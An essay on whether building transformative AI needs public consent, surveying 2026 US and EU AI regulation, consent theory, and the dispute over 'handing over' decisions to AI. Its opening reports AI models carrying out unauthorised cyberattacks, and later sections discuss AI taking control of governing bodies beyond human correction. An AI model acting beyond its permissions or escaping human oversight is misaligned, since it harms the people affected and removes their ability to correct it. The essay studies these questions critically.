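# Public Consent to Transformative AI: How Public Opinion and Whistleblower Disclosures Influence AI Policy

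## Who decides about AI, and how the public can reach them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at almost everything. Neither term has an agreed test, and people disagree about how near either is. But the subject has become practical. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026), people knew AI two years ago mostly as a tool for research and generating images, while today's leading models solve complex problems on their own, write internal code and have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

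A small number of people are now deciding whether and how fast to build ever more powerful AI systems, what safeguards to put around them and who will control them afterwards. Everyone else will live with the results. In a November 2026 letter, the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper listed some of the people who already worry about how AI will affect them: young workers who see it eliminating entry-level jobs, families with rising energy bills, and farmers who fear that data centres will drain their water (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also asked his party's next Senate leader to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance their own abilities without human direction. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland senator running for that post, replied that Congress must make sure the American people decide how AI develops, rather than a handful of technology leaders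 (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). His reply combines a factual claim, that technology leaders decide now, with a moral claim, that the public should, and the two need separate evidence.

### Companies, governments and the law in late 2026

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the American companies with a clear lead are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Executives and boards at these companies decide what to train, when to start and, for the most part, when a model is fit for release.

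Even a pause in AI development would depend heavily on the companies. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance interviewed for Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), thinks it is uncertain whether the federal government has any legal mechanism to mandate an industry-wide pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written on X that he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were truly global and included China, which he thought unlikely. People outside the company can disagree with those terms, but they have no vote on them.

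The US Congress has legislated little on AI. In June 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI. A year later, *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Brooks Pierce, still found no comprehensive statute. Late in 2026, Newsweek described bills on subjects ranging from copyright to kill switches waiting in committee.

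President Trump has filled part of the gap with executive orders, which direct federal agencies but cannot create powers that Congress never granted. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told his advisers to seek a federal law that includes preemption, which stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. The order did not itself invalidate any state law, as Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* points out.

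A second order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed on 2 June 2026. It required agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer then choose together which partners get early access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, with the help of a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. The order disclaims any power to require licences. Just Security, a law and policy journal, observed that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new one.

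The government's next steps looked much less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable; in practice the whole public lost access for a time. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, and it received approval for a broad launch only in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank hostile to the administration, calls this licensing in all but name. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the president holds this power without a statute and that the administration has kept the finished framework secret. This objection concerns legitimacy in the normative sense, the right to make binding decisions for others. The secrecy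 also has a practical effect, because citizens who think the threshold for a dangerous model is too high cannot find out what it is.

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will follow on 1 January 2027. According to KPMG (2026), all three require developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois will also require yearly independent third-party audits from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Because developers will offer the same models in these states as in the rest of the country, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. The laws mostly require documentation and disclosure, and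 they leave the decision whether to build a model to the company.

The European Union has a much broader statute, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. EU legislators completed it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers make, has applied since August 2025 and most of the rest since August 2026, but the last of the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until August 2028.

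### What the public can bring to bear

People outside these institutions can put pressure on them through their opinions and through what they know. Public opinion is the distribution of views across a population, including the views of people who would never raise the subject unprompted. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) argue that public opinion will shape both the direction AI policy takes and the direction it should take. They also warn that people's thoughts, feelings and actions regarding AI may not match, and that survey results depend on the wording, sample and timing.

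Public outcry is visible, concentrated anger or alarm. Polls can show steady disapproval for years without an outcry, and a few thousand furious people can raise one that the majority does not share. According to the Center for American Progress, people increasingly express their distrust of AI as anger at data centres. This may be because data centres, unlike models, have a physical location.

A disclosure is information about an organisation that an insider makes known, whether by reporting to an authority, leaking documents or speaking publicly. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. An engineer who tells a regulator that her company hid a safety incident is a whistleblower, but a colleague who leaks the launch date of the next model has only made a disclosure. Legal definitions of a whistleblower are narrower, so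 someone who fits the ordinary meaning of the word may have no statute that covers their case.

Opinion and information reach policymakers by several channels:

- Elections let voters remove officials, though a ballot does not record which issue decided it.
- Polls tell officials what people say when someone asks them. Nobody has to act on the answer.
- Ballot measures, in places that allow them, put a law itself to the voters.
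- Consultations invite comment on a plan; some use a deliberative forum, a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and discuss it before giving their views.
- Protest makes strong feeling visible, at some cost to the protesters.
- Consumer pressure goes straight to the company, when customers leave or threaten to.
- Courts can halt a rule or a company's conduct without any majority behind them, provided that somebody has the right to sue.
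- Leaks and insider reports supply facts that voters and officials did not have.

These are means of influence, but none amounts to consent, an informed and voluntary act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them. The influence is often indirect. Elections, for example, work partly because politicians fear losing the next one. In the letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, the senator told his party, which will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, that it has a "two-year audition" before the presidential election, and named AI safety as one of three things it must deliver.

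Leaks can affect a policy before it is adopted. A draft of the December 2025 order on state laws appeared in news reports. Many members of Congress objected, including Republicans, and the administration delayed the order. The version Trump signed put limits on the call for preemption that were not in the draft, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). This case is only suggestive, because Republican objections might have forced the change even without press coverage.

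Companies use many of the same channels, with more money. Newsweek reported on a post in which Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman from Kentucky, complained that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and fund politicians through political action committees. He does not think Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

### From disclosure to enforcement

Before a disclosure can end in a rule that actually binds a company, a good deal has to happen, usually in this order:

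disclosure or event → attention → salience → a place on the agenda → proposal → adopted rule → enforcement

Journalists and the public have to notice an issue and keep caring about it. Its salience is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. Policymakers have to make time for it over other issues, a stage political scientists call agenda-setting. Somebody then has to draft a proposal, a legislature or agency has to adopt it, and an authority has to enforce it.

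A disclosure can fail to lead to enforcement at any of the six steps, and the number of steps alone makes failure likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has happened. The chance that a disclosure leads to enforcement is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

Salience is easy to confuse with preference, which is the side a person takes. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll that found a very lopsided preference, with 91% of Americans wanting the US to establish safety guardrails for AI. Yet AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaigns for the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). A voter can want guardrails and still vote based on the price of groceries. Senator Bernie Sanders described the campaign differently, telling CNN that AI had become a major issue all over the country,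 though a major issue does not necessarily decide votes.

In September 2026, AI had Congress's attention and a place on its agenda, but proposals were not becoming law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of others, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) described lawmakers as more willing to regulate but warned that progress might be slow. By the end of the month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only plausible action before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

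The EU passed the AI Act but ran into difficulty enforcing it. The European Commission had asked two standards bodies to write technical standards that would help makers of high-risk systems comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. By then, legislators had postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were missing. In the US, the Justice Department's task force could also prevent state laws from being enforced, however popular they are, if courts strike them down.

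Governments can also skip steps between public opinion and policy. Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April 2026. The president signed his order in June, which the Center for American Progress says Mythos triggered, and export controls followed ten days later. Enforcement began about two months after the announcement, without a new statute or any obvious role for mass opinion. Officials may simply have been alarmed by the same news as everyone else, so a rule that follows a public scare is weak evidence that the public caused the rule.

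Similar caution applies to laws that the public likes. Congruence means that policy matches majority opinion. Responsiveness is a stronger claim, that policy changed because opinion changed. If most New Yorkers share the national wish for guardrails, their state's law is congruent with their opinion. But Governor Kathy Hochul made her approval of the bill conditional on an amendment, and the amended version, which became law in March 2026, brought New York into line with California, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. All of that could have happened without any change in New Yorkers' opinions. Calling the law responsive would require evidence that it would have been different if public opinion had been different.

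## Does building transformative AI need the public's consent?

A government can do what most people want without having their consent, because consent requires their permission. A surgeon who operates without asking the patient commits assault, even if the operation succeeds. Several critics of frontier AI developers think these companies are like that surgeon because they never asked the public.

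Public consent to building AI can mean that every person has given permission, as each patient does before surgery. It can also mean that institutions accountable to the public have authorised it, even if millions of people object. Philosophers have debated the difference between these two kinds of consent for more than three centuries, mostly in relation to governments.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

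The classic case for actual consent is in John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke held that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. Because few people ever swear such an agreement, he allowed for tacit consent, which a person gives through conduct instead of words. Owning land in a country or merely travelling on its highways was enough. Locke also based majority rule on consent. He argued that people who agree to form a political community thereby agree to go along with its majority, because otherwise the community could never act.

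David Hume found this unbelievable. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), he pointed out that almost all governments began in conquest or usurpation. He also denied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on daily wages freely chooses to stay in his country. Hume compared this to claiming that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. People who dislike the risks of superintelligence are worse off than the peasant in one respect, since they could not escape those risks by moving to another country.

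Silence can count as consent, as when a chairman proposes moving a meeting, asks for objections and hears none. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons set out the conditions for this. People must know that their consent is being sought, have a definite period in which to object, and be able to object reasonably easily and without severe consequences. Simmons concluded that hardly anyone has tacitly consented to their government. The public has not tacitly consented to frontier AI either, because no developer has asked people worldwide for their consent and set a date for objections.

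Hypothetical consent concerns what people would agree to, or could not reasonably refuse. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) sets out the best-known modern theory of this kind, in which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Scanlon was explaining what makes acts wrong, and did not claim that anyone had actually agreed. Ronald Dworkin wrote in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If a neighbour would be unreasonable to refuse someone the use of her car in an emergency, it may be right to take the car, but she has still not lent it. Similarly, even if people would be foolish to refuse transformative AI, it does not follow that they have accepted it.

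The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks for something closer to actual consent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he says that sharing power with AI agents may ultimately be the right path for humanity, but he wants people to choose it deliberately, knowing what they are doing and why.

### Authorisation by democratic institutions

Democracies usually act without every citizen's permission. A legislature may have every right to approve a new airport, even though voters who opposed it have not consented. This democratic authorisation depends on a process with equal votes, free debate, courts that protect minorities, and another election in a few years.

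Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) separates two grounds on which people call such decisions legitimate. A decision has input legitimacy when it reflects what citizens want (government *by* the people) and output legitimacy when it solves their common problems well (government *for* the people). Voters have little direct input into central banks, whose legitimacy rests mostly on output. An AI company that cured cancer would have strong output legitimacy, but perhaps no input legitimacy.

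*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know better than her patients what they should eat, but this does not entitle her to lock their fridges. Rost also explains why central banks are an imperfect precedent. Legislatures delegate power to central banks because they can watch what the banks do and take the power back.

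Being open about its decisions does not give an AI company democratic authority to make them either. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that describes the values and priorities it wants its Claude models to have. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits the company with seriousness but argues that transparency is not the same as democratic authorisation. People can read what Anthropic decided, but they had no part in the decision. The article calls the underlying problem a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles that govern AI behaviour.

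Under the all-affected principle, such a body would include everyone whose interests its decisions affect. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), Robert Goodin argued that a group cannot settle its own membership by voting, since it would first need to know who may vote. Nor can it include only the people a decision will actually affect, because that depends on which option wins, which depends on who votes. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone the decision *might* affect, which, taken literally, gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

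For zoning rules and school budgets, most people would treat this result as a reason to abandon the principle. The result is much less strange for superintelligence, which could plausibly affect everybody. One of Goodin's fallbacks, compensating outsiders harmed by a decision, also fails in the worst case because nobody would be left to compensate.

### The risk-imposition argument

These ideas come together in an argument that critics of the AI race make often, though rarely step by step. Its premises are:

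1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to a serious risk of death, or of permanently losing control over their future.
2. Nobody may expose people to a risk that serious without their consent.
3. People have not given their consent.

If all three are true, it is wrong for developers to build superintelligence, at least for now. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the angriest version of this argument. Its example is a hypothetical fertiliser company in Toronto that announces its new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop the company, and the essay argues that AI companies deserve no gentler treatment when their own chief executives speak of human extinction.

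**How serious is the risk?** Experts disagree about the probability, and nobody can calculate it from past cases, as insurers do for car crashes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Even a small probability is serious, because a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 60 million people who die each year from all causes. The leading developers can't easily dismiss the danger, since Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

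The argument is weaker for transformative AI that falls well short of superintelligence. Such systems could put millions out of work, which is a grave harm, but people do not normally need their competitors' consent to compete with them. Mill owners, for example, adopted the power loom without asking handloom weavers to approve it. Governments may owe displaced workers a great deal, and voters can reasonably demand a say in how fast this happens, but the case for a right of refusal depends mostly on the catastrophic risks.

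**Would a consent rule forbid everything?** Drivers, airlines, chemical plants and people who go to work with a cough all put others at some risk without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explored this problem in "Informed Consent Out of Context" (2006). A patient who refuses an operation stops only that operation, but when a risk falls on a whole population, a rule of unanimous consent would let one person block the project for everyone. A society with that rule could build very little. Keeping things as they are could also violate the rule, since leaving a dangerous road as it is exposes people to risk too.

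The objection succeeds against the premise as stated, but Hansson still set conditions on imposing risks. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), he proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic arguably meets this criterion, because most people who bear the risk also travel by road or eat food delivered by lorry, and they live under traffic laws that their representatives can change.

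The race to superintelligence is much harder to fit into that description. The founders and investors stand to gain enormously, while a farmer in Malawi faces the same risk of extinction but owns no shares and has no vote. She might gain too, if AI brings new medicines. But *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critique of two hopeful essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), observes that the essays prominently feature poor and sick people in developing countries as beneficiaries and give them no part in deciding which risks are acceptable.

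The premise therefore needs a weaker form: nobody may impose a catastrophic risk on everyone without either their consent or authorisation through a fair process in which they have a voice. This version permits roads and vaccines. But it also allows a fair process to approve superintelligence over the objections of people who don't accept the risk, which the critics wanted to rule out.

**Have people consented by using the products?** Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Their choice to use it deserves some weight, but it isn't consent to the risks of superintelligence. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a cover letter agrees, at most, to the terms of that service. Giving up the chatbot would not protect her from a more dangerous model next year, so Simmons's conditions are again not met. Even if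 every user had accepted the risks of superintelligence, around seven in eight people in the world would not have.

According to Truthdig, Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning to let people in large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, but the company never set one up.

### Ignorance, delay and rivals

Some people accept that the public has not consented to transformative AI but don't think this should stop anyone from building it. One reason they give is that most citizens know too little about AI to decide. Many probably do, but surgeons still have to ask for consent from patients who know little about medicine, and have to explain the procedure to them first. Public ignorance is a better argument against a snap referendum than against seeking consent, and deliberative forums are one way to address it.

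Persuading people is also different from informing them. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary on a petition, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who remembers hearing colleagues say that the company had to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let them build it. If he remembers correctly, at least some people inside OpenAI expected an informed public to refuse.

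A more troubling objection is that people will also die because of the wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for otherwise fatal conditions, namely ordinary ageing and disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. In Bostrom's models, which count the interests of people alive today, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

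Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would end all deaths immediately. About 60 million people, or 0.7% of the world's population, would then die during a one-year delay. Counting lives alone, the delay would still be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Whether another year of safety research would reduce the risk that much is an empirical question, and people who expect the research to progress slowly will favour building it sooner.

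But surgery is an odd comparison for opponents of consent to choose, because medicine insists on consent most firmly when surgery is risky, and patients may refuse an operation even when the surgeon's calculations favour it. Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician who worries about being killed by AI before turning 65, makes this kind of refusal in *Full speed ahead*, calling the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter defending the paper grants that its stance is one component of a plausible ethics, not a view to endorse all things considered. The discussion also mentions ordinary preferences that the calculation leaves out, such as wanting one's children to be happy or wanting to live in a world one understands, and asking people is a good way to find out how much those preferences matter.

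Developers also say that if they stop, a less careful rival will build superintelligence anyway. Governments may be the most eager rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that the most powerful systems will be built at the behest of governments seeking influence abroad. If a rival would build it anyway, one company's restraint might not make anyone safer. That affects how much blame the company deserves, but it does not mean the public has consented. Every competitor can also make the same excuse, each believing itself the careful one, and together they create a danger that each blames on the others. The excuse is most convincing from a developer that is openly working for an agreement that would bind every developer.

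*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) doubts that general intelligence is good for a species in the long run, and asks whether anyone should build AGI at all. It doesn't call for a ban, but it would require developers to show that the risks are manageable, rather than leaving opponents to show that they aren't. Even readers who don't accept the evolutionary theory may find this reasonable while these questions remain open, since developers stand to profit.

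### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures put a consent condition into a public demand. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Hinton, the AI pioneer, and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, among the signatories. The nonprofit that organised it campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The operative part of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it:

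1. broad agreement among scientists that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and
2. "strong public buy-in."

The Statement's second condition is unusual because it would keep the ban in place until the public wanted it lifted, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complaining that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

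But "buy-in" is vague. The Statement does not define which public it means, how large a majority counts as strong, or whether a poll would do instead of a vote. The term most naturally means broad approval, which is less than consent and may be less than democratic authorisation. The signatures cannot show whether the public approves, because signers select themselves.

The best-known critic of the Statement was Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI and later joined OpenAI. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* recounts that Ball thought any workable version would need a global body with dangerous, essentially unchecked power. He also could not see how existing research would continue under a ban that lasts until someone proves safety. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can say what they care about before designing the policy. Max Tegmark, the institute's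 president, pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour without first defining "child" or "labour".

Tegmark is right about definitions, but the child labour analogy does not answer Ball's worry about enforcement. A ban on child labour protects a country's own children whatever its neighbours do, while a country that bans superintelligence is still exposed to systems built elsewhere. However, Ball's worry is an objection to only one way of enforcing a prohibition, and governments have restricted dangerous technologies before without giving anyone unlimited power.

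### Critics of democratic control

Other critics doubt that AI needs more democracy. Johannes Himmelreich's "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023) opposes the popular demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Participation takes time and money that busy people do not have, and Himmelreich does not think it is the right kind of response to the injustices that usually motivate the demand. A public meeting about a biased hiring algorithm, for example, may not remedy the bias. He would instead improve the democratic quality of the agencies and executives that already carry out collective decisions.

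This criticism largely doesn't affect the risk-imposition argument. Himmelreich objects to broad, direct participation, but the weaker form of the consent premise requires only a fair process that gives those at risk a voice. A competent regulator under an elected legislature might meet that requirement and avoid the objection. As of late 2026, no such regulator in the United States has the power to refuse permission to build a superintelligence.

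In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries more about majorities overriding minorities. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and votes on every new building, where the Muslim minority would probably never get a mosque. Masley argues that if half the population hates a product and a quarter likes it, that hatred doesn't give the half a right to abolish it. He calls the opposite view "homogenizing democracy" and sees it in campaigns against data centres, where opponents say that nobody wants AI even though about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily.

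This argument is persuasive for chatbots, but a mosque does not threaten the lives of people who stay outside it. Masley recognises this difference, writing in the same essay that AI could impose huge risks "that citizens never signed up for" and comparing control over them with control over whether one's neighbours have nuclear weapons. A defender of liberty can therefore hold both that the majority should leave chatbot users alone and that nobody should build superintelligence without the majority's consent.

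Wide participation would also bring in views that many AI staff dislike. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, on Google's attempt to set up an outside ethics board. Critics attacked the appointment of a conservative think-tank president over her remarks about gay and transgender people, members resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week of the announcement. Most of humanity is more conservative than the average Google employee, so a company that cannot tolerate one conservative adviser will find it hard to share decisions with the whole public.

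### What could a 64% American majority authorise?

The institute's poll found that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 4.1%. If 64% of Americans had instead voted to build superintelligence, they would be about 2.6% of humanity, even if children split the same way as adults.

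The vote would count as actual consent only from the people who said yes, and only to risks to themselves. As authorisation, it could also bind the outvoted 36%, who belong to the same political community and will vote again. A lawful majority can bind them on many subjects, though perhaps not on whether to gamble with their lives. The vote could not bind a Kenyan or a Brazilian in the same way. In Locke's terms, they never joined the community whose majority decided, and under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, the other 96% of humanity should have had votes too.

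Americans could reply that every country makes decisions that affect foreigners. The Federal Reserve, for example, doesn't consult Argentina before raising interest rates. People put up with this partly because the effects are limited and their own governments can respond, but no government could respond to extinction. The political theorist Landemore argues that neither Washington nor Beijing can answer the question of what AI is for alone, and the same surely applies to whether everyone should face this risk.

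Anyone who refuses withholds their own consent, so the refusal of the 64% who actually said no establishes that consent is missing. It does not prove that a ban would be legitimate, because a ban also burdens other people, including sick people abroad who might have benefited from the technology.

An international treaty is the obvious way to get beyond 4%, but a treaty carries only the authority of the governments that sign it. About a sixth of humanity lives in China, where citizens cannot vote the national government out. Landemore admits that a quick global consultation through AI platforms would also have limited legitimacy, because the platforms' users do not represent the world. She adds that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. That is a fair defence of an imperfect start, but it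 assumes that there will be time for corrections.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

By late 2026 the debate had shifted from whether to build superintelligence to who would be in charge afterwards. Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had quietly accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He urged people to reject this "silent consensus", which he said rests on a feeling of inevitability and "is not consensus because people agree it is good" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). OpenAI published an essay based on the lecture, Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, on 18 November, with a note that the views were his own.

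In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) found that the idea of letting an AI choose humanity's direction, which others had started calling "handoverism", was common among AI researchers in San Francisco. Teslo asked where "the consent of most of humanity" would come in. Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes in defence of the idea, said that if people built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the right goals, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and for humanity. His defence doesn't specify who would have to be satisfied.

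The dispute became personal on 25 November. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic. They said that a consensus had formed among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report set this beside public remarks by rival executives, who had not named the company:

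- Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."
- Sam Altman: "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. He also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions.

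Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not trade away "legitimacy or self-determination" for greater efficiency or security. He opposed letting AI govern society, but he thought giving it more autonomy in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug was often desirable and would save lives. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he then accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

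The executives state almost the same position on the central question. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same phrase about handing governance to AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. All of them also sell systems that take over more and more decisions, and each has a commercial interest in looking like the one who keeps humans in charge.

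Observers disagreed about how much to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his previous remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record but was not reassured by it. He thinks most AI companies know that people do not want a handover, have no better plan, and talk about "doing something democratic" in the hope that a solution will turn up. He knows of no alternative that is not at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

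Some people defend a handover on principle. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, responds to the complaint that a handover would disenfranchise humanity. It argues that, on several plausible views, a decision-making system is desirable because of the quality of its decisions, whether or not it includes democratic input. It adds that the default path might disenfranchise enormous numbers of digital minds, and suggests a compromise in which humans keep nearby resources and stay involved in the decisions they care about most. The argument from decision quality is a very pure form of output legitimacy, so Estlund's objection that deciding well does not give anyone the right to decide applies directly to it.

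Even if people agreed to a handover, they might also need to be able to revoke their consent. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a proposal for letting the public report problems with AI systems already in use, counts this power as part of democratic legitimacy. Rost tests the idea of a superintelligence with limited governing powers against six requirements, including accountability and the ability of humans to correct it, and finds structural failures on four. Most of the requirements depend on people being able to understand and oversee what the system does, so they would tend to fail together. A generation that voted for such a system might therefore give consent that neither it nor its children could withdraw.

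## Theories of how opinion and scandal change policy

Even if the public has a right to a say over AI, its opinion may have no effect on what governments do. A scandal can lead to a major law within two years, while a policy that most people want can go decades without being adopted. Each of the five theories below explains part of this difference. They are mostly compatible but differ on how long the effects of an outcry last and who benefits from it.

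### Multiple streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a solution often exists before the government notices the problem it is applied to. He built on a 1972 model of organisations as garbage cans, in which problems and solutions pile up separately and meet partly by chance. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes the model's description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

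Kingdon described three streams that flow through politics largely independently:

- The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to see as problems.
- The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft and revise, sometimes for years before anyone else is interested.
- The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the national mood.

A crisis or a new administration can open a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity to join the streams. The person who joins them is a policy entrepreneur, who has a favourite proposal and waits for a problem to attach it to. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, attention moves elsewhere and the window closes.

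One of Kingdon's cases was the health maintenance organisation, which provides members' medical care for a fixed fee. Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota doctor, was promoting the idea in 1970, when the Nixon administration was worried about the rising cost of public health insurance and wanted a proposal of its own. Nixon adopted the idea in 1971, and Congress passed a law to encourage such organisations in 1973.

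With enough effort, a writer can describe almost any law as a meeting of three streams. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that this flexibility makes the theory popular but is also its weakness, and that most scholars apply it superficially. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) argue that the theory does not make clear who acts in each stream. Researchers can still test one of its implications, which is that a law passed soon after a scandal should closely resemble a proposal made before the scandal.

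### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a legislature cannot attend to thousands of issues at once, so it leaves most of them to small communities of specialists. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006), Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues call such a community a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it and a powerful, favourable image supports it. While outsiders remain apathetic, the monopoly can absorb pressure for change and policy moves slowly, a process called negative feedback.

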